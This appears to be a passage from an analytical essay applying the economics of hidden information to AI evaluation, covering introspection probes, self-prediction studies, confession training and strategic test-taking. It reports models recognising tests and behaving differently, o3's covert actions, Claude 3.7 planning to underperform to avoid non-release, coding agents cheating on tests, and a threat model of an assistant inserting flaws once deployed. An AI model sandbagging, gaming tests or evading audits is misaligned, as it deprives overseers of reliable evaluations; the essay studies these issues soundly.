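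This can't be the whole explanation of the *Inside-Out* result. Moving a cut-off changes which answers count as correct but not their order, and Gekhman and colleagues' measure depends only on the order. Logical deduction is also a different task from recalling who made a bus. However, they trained their probe on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores involved no such training, so training may account for part of the 40% gap.

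A probe might also detect something close to truth rather than truth itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. When a strong association leads a model to a false answer, the hidden states look much like those behind a true answer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect correct answers on one task transfer badly to very different tasks, which is evidence against treating them as readings of a single inner belief. *Inside-Out* trained and tested its probe on the same four kinds of question.

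### Other models as outsiders

A second model can take the teacher's place in the comparison. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations on the question, and others read a different model's activations on the same question.

On the full test sets, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. One reason is that the three main models agreed in their successes and failures on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, and a probe on any of them can detect that.

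Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activations did. There was still no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers onward, which fits the idea that the activations reflect whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory.

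The selection of questions may exaggerate the effect. If the second model's activations partly reflect its own success, a probe that uses them will make errors on exactly the questions where the two models differ. But this could only happen if at least one of the models carries information specific to its own performance. So the experiment suggests that models carry a modest but uncertain amount of model-specific information about factual recall.

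### A model's predictions of its own behaviour

Probes don't show whether a model can report anything about itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by asking models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model must name the second character of the response it would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would answer "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". It must reply without first writing out any reasoning.

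Binder and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) models on up to 30,000 such questions with the correct answers. They trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first, then tested both on new kinds of task.

| Model to be predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
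| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so one being more capable doesn't explain the gap. More data didn't close it either. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama improved little after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%.

A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a different model, with no new questions about itself in the training data. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This makes it less likely that the model had just memorised a description of itself.

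Binder and colleagues propose that the model simulates itself. It internally works out that it would say "Fuji", then reads off the second letter. If so, an internal state drives the report, which meets the condition of using information. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, perhaps because the response is too long to work out internally before replying. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

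The outsider in this experiment has examples of the model's past behaviour but can't run the model. The model's developers can type in the phrase and look at the second letter of the output, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge.

### Similarity and other ways to do without privileged access

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and that Binder and colleagues didn't control for this. Similarly, a twin might predict your answers better than a stranger could, without any access to your thoughts.

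Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed. For pairs of sentences, they measured which one a model gave the higher probability, then asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-copy's. After controlling for the similarity between models, they found no such advantage, either for grammar or in a second experiment on predicting words. In the grammar experiment, a model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25.

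These models had no training in predicting themselves, though, and Binder and colleagues' models in *Looking Inward* did poorly before that training. So the null result doesn't show that the advantage seen after training was due only to similarity. Repeating that experiment with two models that differ only in their seed would be a more direct test.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of introspection. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Under the proposed definition, a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation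 or less. This fits the earlier point that parties with the same files can differ in what they can extract from them.

Their experiment concerned a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after writing a factual one, whatever the setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence. The test was hard because software applies the setting to the network's output probabilities, so the network can detect it only through the words already chosen.

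Results from 2026 are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with 8 billion weights each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model of another family that gave the same answer. This held for every family tested, including one that doesn't write out its reasoning first. However, models from other families are the least similar outsiders available, so the advantage a twin gets from similarity could explain this result too.

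*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier work as showing that models do model themselves better than others, because they have access to their own learned abstractions. It does not conclude from this that they are aware of their own processing.

### Reports about internal states

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that an observer couldn't predict from the input alone, and it must come from a representation of those states, not just from the states themselves. They note that a model also relies on hidden states to decide whether a review is positive, which nobody calls introspection.

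Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which a model is given a few sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. Simple classifiers given only the words of the sentences, before any of the model's layers had processed them, did as well as the model or better, so success at this task does not by itself show that the model has access to its activations. When they tied the labels to an arbitrary pattern of activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the more common label.

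Other researchers had added a pattern representing some concept directly to a model's activations and found that the model could sometimes report the interference. Such a report can't come from the input alone. Singh and colleagues also ran trials that used the prompt to push the model toward the concept, without altering its activations. The four models they tested often reported interference in these trials too, so they may have been reporting only that something was unusual.

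By this standard, even Binder and colleagues' result doesn't show that a model knows its own states, because a model can simulate its answer without representing that it is doing so. That may not matter in a bargain or a test. If a model can act on a fact about its future behaviour that the other side can't work out, it has private information in the thin sense, whether or not it represents its own workings.

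### Describing a tendency acquired in training

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to have a particular tendency and then asked the models about it. They fine-tuned one model on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The training data never described the code as unsafe, but the model's answers afterwards said that the code it wrote was insecure. The researchers reported similar results for models trained to make risky economic choices.

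The experimenters chose the tendency, so they knew about it before the model did anything. The experiment therefore tests whether a model has information about itself, not whether it has information that its trainers lack. Showing an asymmetry would require a further comparison. One team could train the tendency in secret, a second could question the model, and a third could examine only its ordinary outputs. If the second team identified the tendency sooner or more accurately than the third, the model's self-descriptions would have added useful information.

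Song and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the insecure-code result. The text the model first trained on may already have linked flawed code with descriptions of it as dangerous, so learning to write such code could also make those descriptions more likely. The model's description would then be accurate, but the model wouldn't have examined its own behaviour to produce it.

This explanation is harder to apply to an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues discuss. Plunkett's team fine-tuned models to weigh several features in a decision according to randomly generated numbers, and the models could report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, no earlier text could have linked them to the right description. The reports are therefore better evidence that information about a tendency can drive what a model reports about itself, although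 they may come from something stored during training rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens.

Models are much worse at describing tendencies that nobody deliberately trained into them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour. The correlation was 0.04 when models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, 0.19 with a record of their own past behaviour, and 0.24 with the exact test questions.

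The same record was more useful to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, which read each model's history and predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.28. The models also predicted their own behaviour no better when they read their own history than when they read another model's. The paper concludes that the useful information comes from the record, which anyone could read, and not from privileged access. Observing the models in newly generated scenarios took the most resources and did poorly overall, with a correlation of 0.14. It reached 0.56 on a held-out set of tests for misaligned behaviour by AI agents, so observing the models would have helped the trainers more than asking them about that kind of fault.

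### Recognising a test

The last kind of evidence concerns the model's surroundings. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in the two, its test score is less useful for predicting how it will behave afterwards.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, well above guessing. People given the same task reached 0.92, so the models had no advantage over an outsider. An evaluator might still wrongly assume that the models didn't have this information.

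Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. After training against this behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 0.4% of cases, down from 13%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and when the researchers removed such remarks, covert actions became more frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

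A model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so its written reasoning is an incomplete guide to whether it has recognised one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a document released with the model, reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when Anthropic suppressed internal states associated with recognising tests. This suggests that these states, as well as the model's written remarks about tests, can affect its behaviour.

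On the deflationary reading, these models are like the weld network, which responded to yellow light without representing a workshop. Tests often contain invented company names, unusually convenient evidence of wrongdoing, or a file left where the model is bound to find it. A model may have learned to behave more carefully around such features without representing anything as a test. Singh and colleagues' models reported interference whenever something seemed odd, which shows how easily a general response to oddness can be mistaken for something more specific.

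Researchers could vary the cues to find out whether a model is responding to oddness or has a common state for "this is a test". If the model behaves carefully in a real but odd-looking situation and carelessly in a realistic test, it is responding to the oddness. If telling the model that the session is a test changes its behaviour as much as the usual cues do, and in the same direction, such a state becomes more plausible.

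The evaluator always knows that the test is a test, so the model has no advantage there. But the evaluator doesn't know how the model behaves when the cues are absent. The model need not know this either, just as the weld network could not have predicted how it would perform under white lamps. Still, the model's behaviour depends on whether it is in a test or in ordinary use, and the evaluator's score covers only the tests. This is enough to meet the third condition, information that drives behaviour, and it does not require the model to want to pass.

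## Which remedies depend on there being someone who knows

An evaluator who suspects a hidden fault can try to get the information from someone who already has it, or she can measure the fault herself. Economists have designed several methods for getting information from others, but most work only if someone on the other side has it.

### Signals, menus and silence

In signalling, the informed side moves first. *Signalling* (Rasmusen, 2005) works through Spence's example of education. Half the workers produce 5.5 and half produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education adds nothing to output, but it costs an able worker about 1.45 and a less able one 4. Suppose employers pay 5.5 to educated workers and 2 to everyone else. An able worker who studies gets 4.05 after the cost of education, instead of 2. A less able worker would get only 1.5 by studying, so he doesn't, and employers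 can infer ability from education. If education cost everyone the same, less able workers would study too, and employers couldn't infer ability from it.

The workers in this example know their ability. But even a worker who didn't know his ability could find studying hard and give up, and employers could learn from his choice because the difficulty affected it. If workers had to decide before they found out how hard studying was, they would all choose alike, and employers would learn nothing from their choices.

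In screening, the uninformed side moves first and offers a menu. Suppose a used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, minus $4,000 if it breaks down in the first year and needs repair. Good cars break down 10% of the time and bad cars 50%, so on average they are worth $9,600 and $8,000 to the buyer. Sellers know which kind they have, and value good cars at $9,000 and bad ones at $7,000. If half the cars are good, a random car is worth $8,800 on average to the buyer, which is less than sellers of good cars will accept. So the buyer offers a choice of $9,500 with a warranty, under which the seller pays for any repair in the first year, or $7,900 without one.

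| | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the warranty to the owner | $400 | $2,000 |
| Owner's return with the warranty | $9,100 | $7,500 |
| Owner's return without it | $7,900 | $7,900 |

Owners of good cars choose the warranty and owners of bad cars don't, so each owner's choice reveals his car's quality and all the cars trade.

Now suppose the owners know no more than the buyer. Each thinks his car has a 30% chance of breaking down, expects the warranty to cost him $1,200, and chooses it because he expects to net $8,300 with it and $7,900 without it. The warranty no longer screens the cars, so the buyer learns nothing from it, but it still insures her fully, since she pays $9,500 for something worth $10,000 whichever car she gets.

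Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, also points out that a buyer with a full warranty doesn't need to work out the quality. In his model, the seller knows the quality and the buyer dislikes risk. She takes anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead her, so even a monopolist offers a full one. Her inference depends on the seller knowing the quality, but a full warranty would protect her even if he didn't. Grossman assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas a factory whose lamps are under full warranty might be careless with them. A long warranty also doesn't always indicate quality. *Warranty Signalling and Reputation* describes a market with an established product and a new one, in which the less reliable product may carry the longer warranty.

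Grossman's account of voluntary disclosure depends more on a knower. A seller offers a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. He may say nothing or say "at least six", but he can't lie, because the buyer can count them later. If he says "at least six", she should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who has counted therefore does best to give the exact number.

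This reasoning fails if the seller may not have counted. Suppose half the sellers haven't, and every number of apples is equally likely. The buyer should expect about 41 apples in a box whose seller says nothing. Sellers who haven't counted have 50 on average, and those who have counted fewer than 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for them. So the buyer can treat silence as very bad news only if she is confident that the seller has counted.

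If lying carries no penalty, how much a seller can convey depends on how closely his interests match the buyer's. *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives an example in which the truth is a number from 0 to 10 and the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were 1 higher. The speaker can credibly convey whether the number is above or below 3, but not its exact value. If he wants the listener to act as if it were 8 higher, he can't credibly convey anything.

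### Remedies that need no informed party

A buyer can have a car inspected whether or not its owner knows anything. Rasmusen remarks that a mechanic may even learn more about the car than its owner knows, which reverses the asymmetry.

Random audits can also find faults that nobody suspects. Suppose the factory with white lamps X-rays 200 randomly chosen welds that its network has passed. If 2% of the passed welds are cracked, the chance that the sample contains no cracked weld is less than 2%. The weld firm's photographs favoured welds with a particular tint, and choosing at random prevents that bias in the audit. Audits can also deter people who know they are cheating, but they can detect faults even when there is no one to deter.

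An evaluator can also shrink high scores toward the average, or start using facts she already has, as British insurers eventually did with postcodes. She needs only her own records for either remedy. Inspection and audit are more expensive, and they find only faults that the inspector can recognise.

These remedies all have counterparts for trained systems:

| Remedy | Counterpart | What the system itself must have |
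|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Rewarding answers that come with a checkable proof | An ability to produce proofs more easily for right answers than for wrong ones |
| Screening | Letting the system pass, or stake points on its answers | An internal state that tracks errors and affects the choice |
| Disclosure | Asking for honest reports, or rewarding them | Usable information about the fault that can affect the report |
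| Warranty | Making the developer pay for failures | Nothing |
| Inspection | Testing under new conditions | Nothing |
| Random audit | Checking a random sample of real outputs | Nothing |

In the invented geography quiz, for example, the option to pass screens the passing model's answers but not the inert model's.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward disclosure. After answering a user, the model is instructed to write a separate confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubtful decisions. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and receive another for admitting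 that it cheated.

According to the revelation principle, a general result in economics about such arrangements, any contract under which people lie can be replaced by one that has the same outcome and gives them no reason to lie. As Rasmusen points out, this assumes that the party who writes the contract can't break it. OpenAI's method likewise depends on keeping the two rewards separate, since a model that lost reward for admitting a violation would have a reason to hide it.

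OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tried it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed could be much higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 22% of cases, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

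In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling its judge. But a model that cheated can easily show how, and a judge can easily check this, so a true confession should succeed more often.

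They tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge got worse at spotting violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

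OpenAI reports that almost all the missing confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. One would expect this if rewarding honesty can bring out information but can't create it. The judge doesn't have the right answer either, and rewards an account that is well supported by evidence. If neither the model nor the judge has information about a fault, a convincing report that there was no fault could earn a high score.

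Confessions may also omit the most useful information. In tests for deliberate underperformance, Barak and colleagues found that confessions appeared to get worse after training. In most of the failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to avoid a score that would prevent its release. They add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about, but not to faults nobody thought to ask about.

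It is unclear whether a confession is disclosure. The model may only be inspecting its answer as any reader could, for example by counting the words in a sentence. Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model can also draw on its activations from when it wrote the answer, and they hope to compare confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about another model's. Without that comparison, an accurate confession isn't evidence of private information, though it may still be an easy way to inspect the answer.

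### When the information exists but goes unreported

Some recent experiments suggest that models often recognise the problems that a reward for disclosure would encourage them to report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied programming agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, when a test conflicted with the written specification. The agents cheated in 467 episodes. In 454 of these, two other models acting as judges agreed that the agent's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict. Some models told the user about the conflict much more often than others.

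*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 103 episodes that it classes as legitimate self-correction. A classifier detected a concern about the testing setup in 68 of them, but such concerns often didn't reach anyone responsible for dealing with them. In cases like these, a developer who can read the agent's reasoning may not need a confession.

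However, models don't always report the information that drives their behaviour. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model trained to leave certain ingredients out of recipes. Training raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some access to the information, since another kind of self-report was more accurate than a probe. An evaluator who asked only for a list would have concluded that the model had almost no constraints.

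A model's accurate answer about its own behaviour may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* found that asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself. An evaluator who measures behaviour directly doesn't depend on what the model can report.

### What developers know and outsiders don't

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats gaps in scientific understanding and information asymmetries as separate problems. Developers can't always predict what a model will do or explain why it did it. For example, one study found that models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, although their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. This kind of flaw can cause harm even if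 nobody knows about it.

Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but they haven't disclosed much of this. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than their public ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons to keep training data secret, such as security and protecting intellectual property, but note that secrecy can also conceal the use of unlicensed material. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, since developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

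This is ordinary information asymmetry, and the informed parties are people. Suppose two firms sell weld-inspection networks that both score 98%. Firm A also tested its network under white lamps, found that it missed most of the cracks, and withheld the result. Firm B never ran that test. The two networks look the same to a buyer, and a regulator might describe both as models that hide their faults. She might then question the networks or pay for research on their activations, when all she needed from Firm A was its test result.

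Firm A's network can't reveal the test result because the firm ran the test after training ended, so the weights contain no information about the result. A language model also has no information about its developer's final tests unless the developer trains it further on the results or includes them in its input.

A duty to publish test results would expose the fault in Firm A's network but not in Firm B's. It would also give firms a reason to avoid tests they might fail. Buyers could distrust a firm that published nothing, but, as with the apples, silence is weaker evidence of a fault when the firm may not know. Requiring every firm to run a white-lamp test and publish the result would expose both faults. A warranty against missed cracks might also expose both, since it would give Firm B a reason to find out how its network performs.

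### Whether to treat a model as a player

The remaining dispute is about whether evaluators should design tests as they would for an informed opponent. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that they should. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times if none of the tests reveals insecure code. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to insert security flaws once in use. What a clean record shows depends on how a misaligned assistant would behave:

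| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Its chance of passing | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws 1% of the time, regardless of circumstances | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Can't tell tests from use, and picks the rate that suits it best | 37% | 27% |
| Recognises every test and behaves well in it | 100% | 50% |

In the middle row, the assistant's best rate is about one flaw in 1,000 tasks. If it passes the tests, it inserts about ten flaws in the 10,000 uses. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that only occasionally sees unmistakable evidence that it is in real use. It may do best to behave well until it sees such evidence, in which case more tests don't help.

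They say that none of this requires consciousness, desires or true understanding, because a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically. One of their examples is an experiment by Wilke and colleagues with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to remove the fast copiers, so they measured copying rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and fast the rest of the time.

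The opposing position is that agency theory, the economics of people who act on others' behalf, assumes motives that selection on a score doesn't require. In Kovařík and colleagues' model, a misaligned assistant gets a payoff of 1 for each flaw it inserts while in use and 0 if the company never uses it. Nothing in the weld network's training corresponds to these payoffs. The network gained nothing from being sold, and its failure under white lamps served no purpose. An evaluator who treats the network as an opponent may spend her budget on disguising tests when she should be testing it under different lamps.

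The digital organisms show when each view applies. The test episodes were part of the selection, so the organisms needed no more of a motive than the weeds that came to look like wheat. A final test whose results never feed back into training can't shape a network in this way. If a network still adapts to such a test, either it is responding to cues that it shares with earlier tests, or it has a more general ability to work out what a test is for. The two positions make different predictions about what an evaluator would find:

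| What the evaluator does | If the system is a strategic player | If only selection on a score is at work |
|---|---|---|
| States a new consequence of scoring well, such as no release | Scores shift toward the outcome the system favours | Scores don't change consistently, unless similar statements affected rewards in training |
| Tests under unfamiliar conditions, but makes it obvious that this is a test | Faults that it can control stay hidden | Faults appear anyway |
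| Retrains the system to remove the faults she found | Remaining faults are mostly where she can't check | Remaining faults are wherever conditions differ from training, whether or not she can check |

The existing evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. OpenAI's o3 behaved worse when researchers removed its remarks about being tested, but training against covert actions may simply have taught it to respond to such cues. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce Claude 3.7's reasoning in a test where, according to the documentation, a high biology score would prevent the model's release. The model first planned to give some wrong answers, then inferred that this was a test of its ethics and submitted correct ones. The initial plan was a response to a stated consequence, as the strategic view predicts. But this is a single example, and the model may have been imitating stories about AI systems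 in its training text.

When a failure would be costly, it seems sensible to allow for a strategic system without assuming that there is one. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into models as simple as theirs. A random audit of real use helps whether or not the system is strategic, provided the system can't tell which outputs someone will check. If ten of the assistant's 10,000 outputs contain flaws, a random sample of 500 has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 2,000 about 89%. The reviewer still has to recognise the flaw, and a strategic assistant would tend to choose flaws that look like correct code or honest mistakes.
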